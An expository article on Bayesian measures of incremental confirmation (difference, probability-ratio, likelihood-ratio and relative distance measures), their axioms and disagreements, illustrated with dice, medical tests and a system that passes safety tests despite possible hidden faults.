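# Measures of incremental confirmation and their dependence on the contrast hypothesis

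## What does it mean for evidence to confirm a hypothesis by some amount?

In epistemology and the philosophy of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it supports it, even if it doesn't prove it. In this sense, dark clouds confirm that it will rain, and a positive allergy test confirms that the patient has the allergy. In Bayesian confirmation theory, by far the most popular account according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, evidence incrementally confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. A measure of incremental confirmation is a formula that expresses this increase as a number. Philosophers have proposed several such measures, which sometimes rank the same cases differently.

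It is hard to say how much evidence confirms a hypothesis, partly because of the formulas for measuring confirmation and partly because the answer depends on the contrast hypothesis, the alternative against which people assess the evidence. People often leave this choice unstated. Both the formula and the contrast hypothesis matter when someone offers a negative result (a test that looked for harm or failure and found none) as a reason to think that a drug, a bridge or an AI model is safe. Few people would deny that such a result supports the claim of safety to some degree, but it is hard to say how much.

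### Priors, likelihoods and odds

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E is taken into account. The posterior, P(H|E), is the probability of H afterwards, and it equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). The likelihood of H, P(E|H), is the probability of E if H is true, so it measures how strongly H predicts E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* acknowledges that "likelihood" is an unfortunate name. A hypothesis can predict the data perfectly and still be almost certainly false. For example, if an umbrella is missing from the hall, the theory that a burglar with a key took only the umbrella has a likelihood of 1, even though it is very improbable.

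These probabilities depend on background information and are not physical frequencies. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, imagines a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no hint as to which. In one sense, the probability of heads on the next toss is already 0 or 1, because the coin's sides are fixed, but in another sense it is 1/2, given what anyone knows. Confirmation theory needs the second sense, which Maher calls inductive probability; many Bayesians use a person's degree of belief instead. On either approach, if the coin lands heads, that confirms that it has two heads, provided one already knows that its sides match. Someone who knew that the coin was an ordinary one would learn nothing about its sides from the toss.

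Bayes' theorem connects the prior, the likelihood and the posterior:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The denominator is the probability of the evidence overall. To find it, multiply the likelihood of each possible hypothesis by its prior and add up the products. With only H and its negation on the table,

P(E) = P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H)

There is a version that avoids the denominator. The odds of a hypothesis with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1, a probability of 2/3 to odds of 2, and a probability of 9/10 to odds of 9. Write the theorem once for H and once for not-H, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

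posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing used this multiplier daily in their wartime codebreaking together. Turing called it the "factor in favour" of the hypothesis, and Good praises the phrase's immediate intuitive appeal in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*.

Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives a simple example, in which a die is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so each six doubles the odds that it is loaded. Someone who starts at even odds reaches odds of 2 (probability 2/3) after one six and odds of 4 (probability 4/5) after two. Any other number multiplies the odds by (2/3)/(5/6), or 4/5, so it counts slightly against loading. The calculation is this simple partly because "not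 loaded" can only mean "fair". When the negation of a hypothesis covers several possibilities, its likelihood is much harder to determine.

### Firmness and increase in firmness

"Confirmed" is ambiguous. In the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of confirmation, and *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, by Fitelson, reproduces his wording. Confirmation as firmness is how probable the hypothesis is on the evidence, while confirmation as increase in firmness is how much the new evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis. Other philosophers call these absolute and incremental confirmation. E confirms H absolutely if P(H|E) is above some threshold, usually at least one half, and incrementally if P(H|E) is greater than P(H).

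Evidence can give a hypothesis a great deal of incremental confirmation without confirming it in the absolute sense. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 99% of the people who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 4,995 also test positive. So 99 of the 5,094 people with a positive result are ill, or about 1.9%. The positive result makes the disease about nineteen times as probable as it was before, but still very unlikely. Hájek and Joyce make the same point in *Confirmation* about a positive AIDS test, which may leave a false alarm more probable than the disease.

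The same positive test lowers the probability that the patient is healthy from 0.999 to about 0.981. That is still close to certainty, but it would be odd to say that the test had confirmed the patient's health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) quotes Good's 1968 remark that one ought not to say that the evidence confirmed a hypothesis if the posterior is close to one but lower than the prior.

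The everyday use of "confirm" does not match either sense exactly. Maher observes that the first head in a series of tosses doubles the probability that a fair coin will land heads a thousand times in a row, yet nobody would call that hypothesis confirmed. Nor does anyone say that rain confirms that triangles have three sides, although that proposition is certain whether or not it rains. The ordinary meaning probably combines some firmness with some increase in firmness. But increase in firmness is the sense that matters for measuring what a particular piece of evidence contributes, because a high posterior probability may be due entirely to the prior.

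In the incremental sense, E confirms H exactly when the absence of E would disconfirm it. The prior is an average of the posteriors on E and on not-E, weighted by how probable each outcome is, so if one posterior is above the prior, the other must be below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a father's guilt, and would have taken the child's denial as confirming it too, on the theory that violence had prompted the denial. Both claims can be true in the firmness sense, since guilt might be probable either way, but not in the incremental sense. The same rule applies to safety tests. If a failure would have lowered the probability that a system is safe, the absence of a failure must raise it, though perhaps only by a tiny amount.

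The other, less intuitive consequence is that a single piece of evidence can confirm hypotheses that contradict each other. In Maher's example, a fair coin is tossed twice. "Heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each start with a probability of 1/4. When the first toss lands heads, each rises to 1/2, and the sequences that begin with tails drop to 0. Similarly, when an antibiotic fails, a bacterial cause becomes less probable and several rival viral diagnoses become more probable. This could not happen under the firmness reading, since two incompatible hypotheses can't both be more probable than not.

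Both Carl Hempel and Carnap conflated the two senses. Maher finds both in Hempel's 1945 study of confirmation, where some principles fit only the incremental sense and others only the absolute one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carnap's numerical "degree of confirmation" is a conditional probability, and so measures firmness, while his yes-or-no notion of confirmation is incremental. Good thought the label was a disaster that had led philosophers into a "quagmire of confusion".

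### Three measures

Defining confirmation as an increase in probability leaves open how to measure the increase. Three measures have dominated the discussion.

- The difference measure, d, is the posterior minus the prior: d = P(H|E) − P(H).
- The probability-ratio measure, r, is the posterior divided by the prior: r = P(H|E) / P(H).
- The likelihood-ratio measure, l, compares how well the hypothesis and its negation predict the evidence: l = P(E|H) / P(E|not-H).

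By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, l is also the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of H. Good's "weight of evidence" is the logarithm of l, so adding it to the prior log-odds gives the posterior log-odds. Turing measured the weight in decibans, by analogy with decibels. One deciban is a tenth of a base-ten logarithmic unit and multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. A six from the suspect die gives about three decibans in favour of loading, and any other throw gives about one deciban against it.

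For the positive disease test, d is about 0.018, r is about 19.4 and l is 19.8. These numbers are on different scales with different neutral points. When the evidence is irrelevant, d is 0, and r and l are both 1 (or 0 if one takes their logarithms).

The difference measure d, the ratio measure r and the likelihood ratio l always agree on whether E confirms H. When the posterior exceeds the prior, their difference d is positive and their ratio r is greater than 1. By Bayes' theorem, r equals P(E|H)/P(E), so r exceeds 1 exactly when E is more probable under H than it is overall. Since P(E) is a weighted average of P(E|H) and P(E|not-H), P(E|H) can exceed it only by also exceeding P(E|not-H), which is the condition for l to exceed 1. The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed covers disconfirmation. We can therefore say that a test result is some evidence for a claim without choosing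 a measure.

They may well have to choose one in order to say which of two results is the stronger evidence. Here the useful notion is ordinal equivalence. Two measures are ordinally equivalent if they rank every pair of cases in the same order, whatever numbers they attach to them. Any measure is ordinally equivalent to its own logarithm, provided its values are positive, because taking logarithms never changes which of two numbers is larger. A less obvious case is the measure of "factual support" that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952:

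[P(E|H) − P(E|not-H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|not-H)]

The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, [P(E|H) − P(E|not-H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|not-H)], runs from −1 to 1. Dividing its numerator and denominator by P(E|not-H) gives (l − 1)/(l + 1), where l is the likelihood ratio P(E|H)/P(E|not-H). This increases whenever l does, so the two measures always rank evidence in the same order of strength.

No such transformation links d, r and l. Starting at even odds, a six from the die scores higher on d than the positive disease test but far lower on l, so d and l rank these two ordinary cases in opposite orders.

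Much of the literature treats ordinally equivalent measures as the same, which keeps the number of serious candidates manageable. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that anyone who adopts this policy can no longer say whether a piece of evidence *substantially* favours one hypothesis over another. This seems right, and it matters for claims about safety. A regulator with only a ranking could say that one set of tests supports a drug's safety more than another set does, but not whether either supports it much.

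### A system that passes its tests

In an invented example, engineers are about to run a test campaign on a system that is in exactly one of three states. It is safe (S), it has a detectable fault (F) that the tests would usually expose, or it has a hidden fault (H), a dangerous defect that the tests would seldom expose. In this example H stands for the hidden fault, but in general formulas it stands for any hypothesis.

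Before the campaign, the engineers assigned a probability of 0.6 to the system being safe, 0.3 to it having the detectable fault, and 0.1 to it having the hidden fault. Let N be the negative result, in which the campaign finds no failure. The probability of N is 1 if the system is safe, 0.05 if it has the detectable fault, and 0.95 if it has the hidden fault.

| State of the system | Prior | Likelihood of N | Prior × likelihood |
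|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (S) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Detectable fault (F) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Hidden fault (H) | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Total, P(N) | | | 0.710 |

The total in the last column is the probability of a negative result before anyone runs a test. The engineers should expect one about seven times in ten, so N will hardly astonish them. When it arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the system is safe:

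P(S|N) = 0.6 × 1 / 0.71 ≈ 0.845

The negative result has raised the probability of safety from 0.60 to about 0.845, so it incrementally confirms S by all three measures, d, r and l. S is also more probable than not, but that was true before the first test and is not a result of the campaign. How strong the evidence is depends on which measure the engineers use, and on whether they are comparing a safe system with one that has the detectable fault, one that has the hidden fault, or some mixture of the two.

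## How do the difference and likelihood-ratio measures disagree?

When the engineers' test campaign found no failure, the probability that their system was safe rose from 0.60 to about 0.845, so the difference measure d is about 0.245. The likelihood ratio l is the probability of this negative result if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is not safe. The first probability is 1, because a safe system always passes. The two faults had a combined prior of 0.4 and contributed 0.015 + 0.095 = 0.11 to the probability of a negative result, so the second probability is 0.11/0.4 = 0.275, and l is 1/0.275, or about 3.6.

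Both numbers are correct. The difference measure d is how much the probability of safety rose, and the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the odds of safety grew. Engineers who were more confident of safety before the tests could have agreed on the likelihood ratio and still got a much smaller d from the same tests.

### How the prior links d and l

Write p for the prior of a hypothesis H, q for its posterior, and L for the value of the likelihood ratio against not-H. The odds form of Bayes' theorem is then

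q/(1 − q) = L × p/(1 − p)

Solving for q gives

q = Lp / (1 + p(L − 1))

and subtracting p gives the difference measure in terms of the prior and the likelihood ratio:

d = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1))

For the engineers, p is 0.6 and L is about 3.64, and the formula returns 0.245 as it should.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1, so for any fixed L the difference d approaches zero as p approaches either value. When p is near 0, d is roughly p(L − 1), so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of one in a million to only about nine in a million. When p is near 1, little probability is left to gain, so even conclusive proof of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.99 adds only 0.01.

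The table below shows how evidence with a likelihood ratio L of 9 changes the probability of hypotheses with different priors p. The last column gives the probability ratio r = L/(1 + p(L − 1)).

| Prior | Posterior | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 8.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.088 | 1.1 |
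| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1.01 |

The probability ratio is close to l for improbable hypotheses and falls steadily towards 1 as the prior rises. The difference rises and then falls. To find its peak, hold L fixed and set the derivative of d with respect to p to zero. This gives

(L − 1)p² + 2p − 1 = 0

and the positive solution is p = 1/(1 + √L). When L is 9, the peak is at a prior of 0.25, which the evidence raises to 0.75. No other prior gives a larger gain. The posterior at the peak is always 1 minus the prior, so the biggest jump runs between two points equally far from one half. Its size is (√L − 1)/(√L + 1), which is 0.5 for a likelihood ratio of 9 and about 0.82 for a likelihood ratio of 100. A single six from the suspect die, with a likelihood ratio of 2, can never add more than about 0.17 to the probability that the die is loaded.

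The formula also applies to disconfirming evidence, where L is below 1 and d is negative. A likelihood ratio of 1/9 reduces the probability of a hypothesis the most when its prior is 0.75, lowering it to 0.25.

The likelihood ratio l limits how large d can be, so a large d requires a fairly large l. For example, evidence that adds 0.5 to a hypothesis's probability must have a likelihood ratio of at least 9. But l can be large even when d is small, because the prior may have been close to 0 or 1. This matters for safety claims, which people often make about systems they already thought were safe.

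The two measures can rank evidence differently only when the priors differ. This happens when comparing support for different hypotheses, or for the same hypothesis at different stages of testing. At any given prior, a higher L means a higher posterior, and so a higher d and a higher r. The engineers can therefore use any of the three measures to determine which of two possible test results would support the claim of safety more, given their current prior.

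### Cases in which the order reverses

Suppose one test raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second test then raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. The first test added 0.40 and the second only 0.09, so the first was far stronger by the difference measure. But the first test multiplied the odds by 9 (from 1 to 9) and the second multiplied them by 11 (from 9 to 99), so the second was slightly stronger by the likelihood-ratio measure.

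One argument for ranking the earlier test higher is that it turned an open question into a fairly settled one. But the later test cut the chance of being wrong tenfold, from one in ten to one in a hundred, while the earlier test cut it only fivefold, from one in two to one in ten.

Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010), in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, recall a dispute that some Florentine gentlemen brought to Galileo in the 1620s about which of two estimates was worse. A horse is worth a hundred crowns, and one person values it at ten crowns and another at a thousand. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini thought the thousand was worse, because it was off by 900 crowns and the other by only 90. Galileo thought the two were equally bad, because each was off by a factor of ten. The measure d applies Nozzolini's method to probabilities by taking their difference. The measures r and l apply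 Galileo's method by taking ratios, r of probabilities and l of odds.

The same chapter gives two numerical examples that philosophers have used to argue opposite sides. Elliott Sober compared a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001. He thought the first was "surely" the larger change in plausibility, although r is higher for the second. Roberto Festa replied by comparing a rise from 0.000001 to 0.1 with a rise from 0.7 to 0.8. He regards the first as larger because it takes a hypothesis from a ridiculously small probability to a noticeable one. Here r agrees with him, while d is slightly higher for the second.

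| Change in probability | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0009 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 0.000001 to 0.1 | 0.099999 | 100,000 | about 111,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.71 |

Each measure disagrees with the other two in one example. The likelihood ratio does so on the two successive tests, the probability ratio on Sober's pair, and the difference on Festa's. These cases alone don't justify much of a conclusion, since anyone who knows the formulas can construct a pair of numbers that makes a rival measure look bad.

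### One axiom for each measure

A more informative question is which general principle each measure depends on. The theorems that answer it assume two background conditions, which d, r and l all satisfy. Under formality, the degree to which E confirms H depends only on P(H and E), P(H) and P(E). These three numbers fix the probability of every combination of H, E and their negations. Under final probability, one piece of evidence confirms a given hypothesis more than another does exactly when it leads to a higher posterior.

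Some published measures violate final probability, obvious as it may sound. One is the difference between the likelihoods, P(E|H) − P(E|not-H), which the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed. A common test result might have a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false, and a rare one might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. The common result scores 0.4 on Nozick's measure and the rare one only 0.099, even though the rare result multiplies the odds of H by 100 and the common one by only 1.8.

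An invented burglary helps explain the axioms that separate d from r. Exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and the prior probabilities are 0.1 for Ames, 0.3 for Brook and 0.6 for Cole. The police find a footprint whose probability is 0.9 if Ames is guilty, 0.35 if Brook is, and 0.175 if Cole is. The footprint raises the probability of guilt to 0.3 for Ames and 0.35 for Brook, and lowers it to 0.35 for Cole.

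*Disjunction of alternatives* is about hypotheses that can't both be true. Suppose a detective weakens "Ames did it" to "Ames or Brook did it". According to this axiom, the footprint confirms the weaker claim more than the stronger one exactly when it raises the probability that Brook did it. The footprint raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.35, so it should confirm the weaker claim more. The difference measure satisfies the axiom because gains in probability add up. The gains of 0.20 for Ames and 0.05 for Brook make 0.25 for the pair. The other two measures violate the axiom, since adding Brook lowers r from 3 to about 1.6 and l from about 3.9 to 2.8.

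The *law of likelihood*, taken here as a principle about degrees of confirmation, states that evidence confirms one hypothesis more than another exactly when the evidence is more probable under the first. The probability ratio satisfies this because r equals P(E|H)/P(E), and P(E) is the same for both hypotheses. The footprint has a probability of 0.9 if Ames did it, and of about 0.49 if Ames or Brook did. The law therefore implies that the footprint confirms the narrower claim more than the broader one, while disjunction of alternatives implies the opposite, so the two principles are inconsistent.

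*Modularity* applies when, once we know whether H is true, learning E2 would not change the probability of E1. It then requires E1 to confirm H to the same degree whether or not we have already learned E2. Repeated throws of the suspect die meet this condition, since they are independent whether the die is fair or loaded. As before, two sixes raise the probability of loading from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5, with a likelihood ratio of 2 both times. But the difference falls from 0.167 to 0.133, and the probability ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.20. So modularity conflicts with any measure that ranks evidence as d or r does.

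Given formality and final probability, disjunction of alternatives holds for all and only the measures ordinally equivalent to d, the law of likelihood for those equivalent to r, and modularity for those equivalent to l. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation states all three results. *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures* (Crupi, Chater and Tentori 2012) proves those for r and l.

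The argument for l starts from formality, which lets us write the measure as a function of L, P(H) and P(E). If P(E) made a separate difference, two results with the same likelihood ratio could take a hypothesis from the same prior to the same posterior yet confirm it to different degrees, which would violate final probability. If P(H) made a separate difference, learning some independent evidence first would change P(H) but not L, so E would confirm H to a different degree, which would violate modularity. The measure therefore depends only on L, and final probability ensures that it increases with L. The proof for r works the same way, except that the law of likelihood rules out the separate influence of P(H).

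Heckerman (1988) partly anticipated the result for l. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* showed that modularity and a few other axioms leave only the likelihood ratio and its monotonic transformations. But Heckerman assumed that the posterior is a continuous function of the prior and the update. This requires probabilities to range over a continuum, so the theorem did not cover even an urn with a known number of balls. Crupi, Chater and Tentori replaced the assumption with final probability, which needs no continuum and has an obvious philosophical motivation.

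Some of these axioms have consequences that their supporters may not want. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi prove that the law of likelihood is inconsistent with the principle that if evidence confirms one hypothesis more than another, it should disconfirm the negation of the first more than the negation of the second. In the burglary, r is higher for "Ames did it" than for "Ames or Brook did it". By the principle, the footprint should then disconfirm the negation of the first, Ames's innocence, more than the negation of the second, Cole's guilt. But by r it disconfirms Cole's guilt more, since it multiplies the probability of Cole's guilt by 0.58 and that of Ames's innocence by 0.78. The difference measure and the logarithm of l satisfy the principle because each gives a negation the same score as the hypothesis with the sign reversed.

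The theorems identify families of measures, and choosing a particular measure from a family takes a further requirement. One such requirement is that the confirmation from two pieces of evidence together must equal the confirmation from one plus the confirmation that the other then adds. If this holds, the only remaining measures are d, the logarithm of r and the logarithm of l, up to the base of the logarithm. In the earlier example, the values of d are 0.40 and 0.09, which add up to 0.49, the total increase from 0.5 to 0.99. The values of l are 9 and 11, and their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 99.

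The theorems replace a dispute about formulas with an easier one about principles. For example, an engineer who combines independent test results has an obvious use for modularity and may not care about disjunctions. The theorems do not prove that one measure is correct, and Crupi, Chater and Tentori explicitly stay out of that debate.

### A third option: the relative distance measure

The relative distance measure, Z, starts from the thought that a probability can only go as far as certainty. It is the share of the available distance that the evidence covers:

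Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)] if E confirms H

Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(H) if E disconfirms H

Z is 0 when the evidence makes no difference, 1 when it proves the hypothesis and −1 when it refutes it. In the engineers' case, the negative result raised the probability of safety by 0.245 out of a possible 0.40, so Z is about 0.61, meaning that the result removed about 61% of their doubt.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, arrived at Z from deductive logic. They wanted conclusive evidence always to score higher than inconclusive evidence. The difference measure fails this requirement, since proving a hypothesis whose probability is 0.9 adds only 0.1, while inconclusive evidence that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4. Of the eight measures they compared, only the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, which is ordinally equivalent to l, met the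 requirement. They tried to repair the other seven by dividing each by the absolute value it takes when the evidence proves or refutes the hypothesis. For d, this means dividing by 1 − P(H) for confirming evidence and by P(H) for disconfirming evidence. All seven repaired measures were the same function, Z.

In effect, Z applies the ratio measure to whichever of H and not-H the evidence makes less probable. When E confirms H, Z equals 1 − P(not-H|E)/P(not-H), so it depends only on the factor by which E lowers the probability of not-H. When E disconfirms H, Z equals r − 1, where r is the ratio P(H|E)/P(H).

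Given formality and final probability, two more axioms single out Z, and both come from an analogy with logic. The first is that when E confirms H, not-H should confirm not-E to the same degree, just as not-H entails not-E if E entails H. The second is that when E disconfirms H, H should disconfirm E to the same degree, just as H refutes E if E refutes H.

The engineers' numbers illustrate the principle for confirming evidence. The negative result confirms safety with a Z of 0.61. Learning that the system is unsafe would raise the probability of a failure in testing from 0.29 to 0.725, which also gives a Z of 0.61. For the same two cases, d is 0.245 and 0.435, and l is about 3.6 and 6.5. Whether the two degrees of confirmation should be equal depends on how seriously one takes the idea that confirmation is a weaker form of entailment.

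With Z included, there are four ways to rank the same evidence. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez construct a set of four cases for which their eight original measures give eight different orders. Here are the changes in probability, with the three familiar measures and Z:

| Change in probability | d | r | l | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 16 | 23.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.39 |
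| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 21.0 | 0.93 |

The order by Z is the reverse of the order by r. The rise from 0.70 to 0.98 ranks last by r, third by d, second by l and first by Z. Four medical tests could easily produce these numbers.

### Arguments that depend on the measure

The measures agree on whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, but many philosophical arguments depend on how much it does. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, examined seven well-known arguments of this kind and found that their validity depended on the measure used. He calls this the problem of measure sensitivity. Their proponents usually hadn't said which measure they were using, so the arguments were missing a premise. Fitelson compared d, r, l and Carnap's relevance measure, P(H and E) − P(H)P(E), which is d multiplied by the probability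 of the evidence.

One of the arguments concerns irrelevant conjunctions. If a six confirms that the die is loaded, it also confirms that the die is loaded *and* that an unrelated coin will land heads. Every measure of incremental confirmation has this consequence, which many people find absurd. The philosopher John Earman replied that it is tolerable as long as the evidence confirms the conjunction less than it confirms the original hypothesis.

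The probability of loading rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and that of the conjunction rises from 1/4 to 1/3. When we add the coin, the difference measure falls from 1/6 to 1/12, the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.5, and Z from 1/3 to 1/9. Carnap's measure also falls. But r is 4/3 in both cases, so adding the coin does not lower confirmation on that measure, and Earman's reply fails. Jan Sprenger, in the handbook chapter *Confirmation and Induction*, calls this consequence of r "certainly unacceptable", since the extra conjunct could be that the star Sirius is a giant light bulb.

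Even d and l, which both support Earman's reply, disagree about the size of the penalty. Adding an independent conjunct multiplies d by the conjunct's probability, so the coin halves it. Under l, the penalty also depends on the prior of the original hypothesis. An argument that needed the measure to fall in proportion to the conjunct's probability would therefore work with d but not with l.

Another argument in the survey is Paul Horwich's treatment of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which suggests that a white shoe confirms it. A common Bayesian response is to accept this and add that a black raven confirms the hypothesis much more. To see what this comparison depends on, suppose that the hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, that 1% of objects are ravens and 80% are non-black whether or not it is true, and that one raven in ten is some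 other colour if it is false. A randomly chosen object is then a black raven with probability 0.010 if the hypothesis is true and 0.009 if it is false, and a non-black non-raven with probability 0.800 if it is true and 0.799 if it is false.

The black raven raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.526, and the white shoe raises it to about 0.5003. Horwich needs the final probability condition to conclude from this that the raven confirms more. The measures d, r, l and Z all satisfy that condition, so his argument works with any of them. It fails with Carnap's measure, which gives the raven and the shoe the same score of exactly 0.00025, because the rarity of black ravens cancels out their greater effect on the posterior. Nozick's measure also gives them equal scores.

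| Argument | d | r | l | Z | Carnap's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant conjunct lowers confirmation | valid | invalid | valid | valid | valid |
| A black raven confirms more than a white shoe | valid | valid | valid | valid | invalid |

So far d, l and Z look equally good, but that depends on which arguments one tests. Brössel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, points out that Z has trouble with irrelevant conjunctions when the evidence is unfavourable. If the die shows a three, the probability of loading falls from 1/2 to 4/9, and that of loading plus heads falls from 1/4 to 2/9. Both probabilities fall by a ninth of their original value, so Z is the same for both hypotheses. With d and l, adding heads to the hypothesis still weakens the effect of the evidence.

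Brössel adds two newer arguments to those about conjunctions and ravens. One, from Fitelson's later work, requires all conclusive evidence to receive the maximum degree of confirmation. This counts against d, since proving a hypothesis adds only the probability it lacked. The other, from Franz Huber, concerns the assessment of theories. Brössel shows that no measure on his list validates all four arguments, so nobody can choose a measure just by collecting the arguments they like and finding the formula that validates them all.

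Fitelson's conclusion in 1999 was more tentative. He found that many of the arguments required d rather than some rival. He also found compelling reasons to prefer d to the logarithm of r, but none in the literature to prefer d to l.

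## Is there a reason to prefer one measure?

Since Fitelson's 1999 survey, philosophers have offered arguments for l, for d and for the relative distance measure Z. Typically, they describe two pieces of evidence, claim that one is clearly stronger, and reject every measure that ranks them the other way. Critics then describe a slightly different pair for which the same reasoning leads to a different conclusion.

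### Adding up independent evidence

Good's weight of evidence is convenient for combining independent test results because it is both additive and modular. Suppose three laboratories test a batch of a drug for contamination, their errors are independent, and all three find the batch clean. The likelihood ratios of their reports are 4, 5 and 10, which correspond to weights of about 6, 7 and 10 decibans. These weights add up to about 23 decibans, so the three reports together multiply the odds that the batch is clean by 200, whatever the prior odds were and whichever report came first.

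Under the difference measure, the credit a laboratory gets for its report depends on when the report arrives. If the probability of a clean batch starts at 0.1, the report with a ratio of 4 adds 0.21 if it arrives first and 0.11 if it arrives last, although the three reports together add 0.86 in any order. This dependence on timing seems wrong if the credit should reflect the quality of the laboratory's work.

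A defender of d can reply that d measures how much a report changes people's opinions, and that the last report did change them less because there was less left to learn. Independence is also more demanding than it looks, because the results must be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If the engineers repeat their test campaign and the system passes again, the likelihood ratio for safety drops from 3.6 for the first pass to about 1.2 for the second, even if the two campaigns are independent for each type of fault. This is because most of the doubt left after the first pass concerned the hidden fault, which the second campaign would probably miss too.

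Another argument for l is based on the type of scale a confirmation measure should be. Stevens (1946) distinguished ordinal scales, on which only the order matters, from interval scales such as Celsius, on which equal differences represent equal amounts. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that if a confirmation measure must be at least an interval scale, only the logarithm of l meets the resulting conditions. This should appeal to anyone who wants to say that test A beats test B by as much as B beats C. But perhaps degrees of confirmation can only be ordered. A defender of d might also say that a gain of 0.1 is the same amount of probability anywhere on the scale.

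Derivations that end with a single formula warrant caution. In 1996 Peter Milne derived r from five conditions and called its logarithm "the one true measure of confirmation", but Huber (2008) showed in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* that a slight variation of the same argument yields l.

### Playing cards and proof

If E is evidence for H, then H is also evidence for E. Molnar (2026) gives seven proofs of this in *On the symmetry of evidential support*. But the strength of support may differ greatly between E's support for H and H's support for E. Eells and Fitelson (2002) used such differences to test the measures in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*.

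If a card drawn from a standard deck is a jack, it is certainly a face card. If it is not a jack, it is a little less likely to be a face card but could still be a queen or a king. So learning that the card is a jack should support "face card" more than learning that it is not a jack counts against it. Similarly, learning that the card is a jack settles whether it is a face card, while learning that it is a face card leaves three possible ranks.

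| Evidence | Hypothesis | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Face card | 0.77 | 4.3 | infinite |
| Not a jack | Face card | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Face card | Jack | 0.26 | 4.3 | 6 |

The probability ratio is the same in the first and third rows, which is a serious objection to r. Carnap's relevance measure has the same defect. But d and l both give sensible answers here, and both satisfy a symmetry that Eells and Fitelson do want: evidence should count against not-H exactly as much as it counts for H (taking l as a logarithm). The card example therefore eliminates some rivals but gives no reason to choose between d and l.

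The measure l meets Fitelson's Logicality requirement, that conclusive evidence receive the maximum score, but d does not. If confirmation generalises entailment, it seems right that no evidence should score higher than evidence that entails the hypothesis.

Logicality alone is a weak requirement. Crupi and colleagues point out that a crude measure that assigns 1 to every case of confirmation, however slight, would satisfy it. The intuition behind it may also be about firmness. A proof makes the hypothesis certain, but if its probability was already 0.99, most of the credit belongs to the earlier evidence. Glass and McCartney (2015) defend l in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, but even they doubt that Logicality is compulsory for someone who only wants to know how much more probable the evidence made the hypothesis.

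### The change in belief itself

The case for d begins with Carnap's phrase "increase in firmness", which suggests a subtraction, and d is the simplest one. James Joyce wrote in 1999 that all Bayesians agree that how strong a piece of evidence is for a person depends on how much learning it would increase that person's confidence in the hypothesis. If so, it is reasonable to measure the increase in the same units as the confidence.

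These units are also convenient for decisions. If a dam's collapse would cost 100 million dollars, an inspection that lowers the probability of collapse by 0.01 lowers the expected loss by one million dollars, whether the probability started at 0.26 or 0.02. Calculating this reduction from the likelihood ratio also requires a prior.

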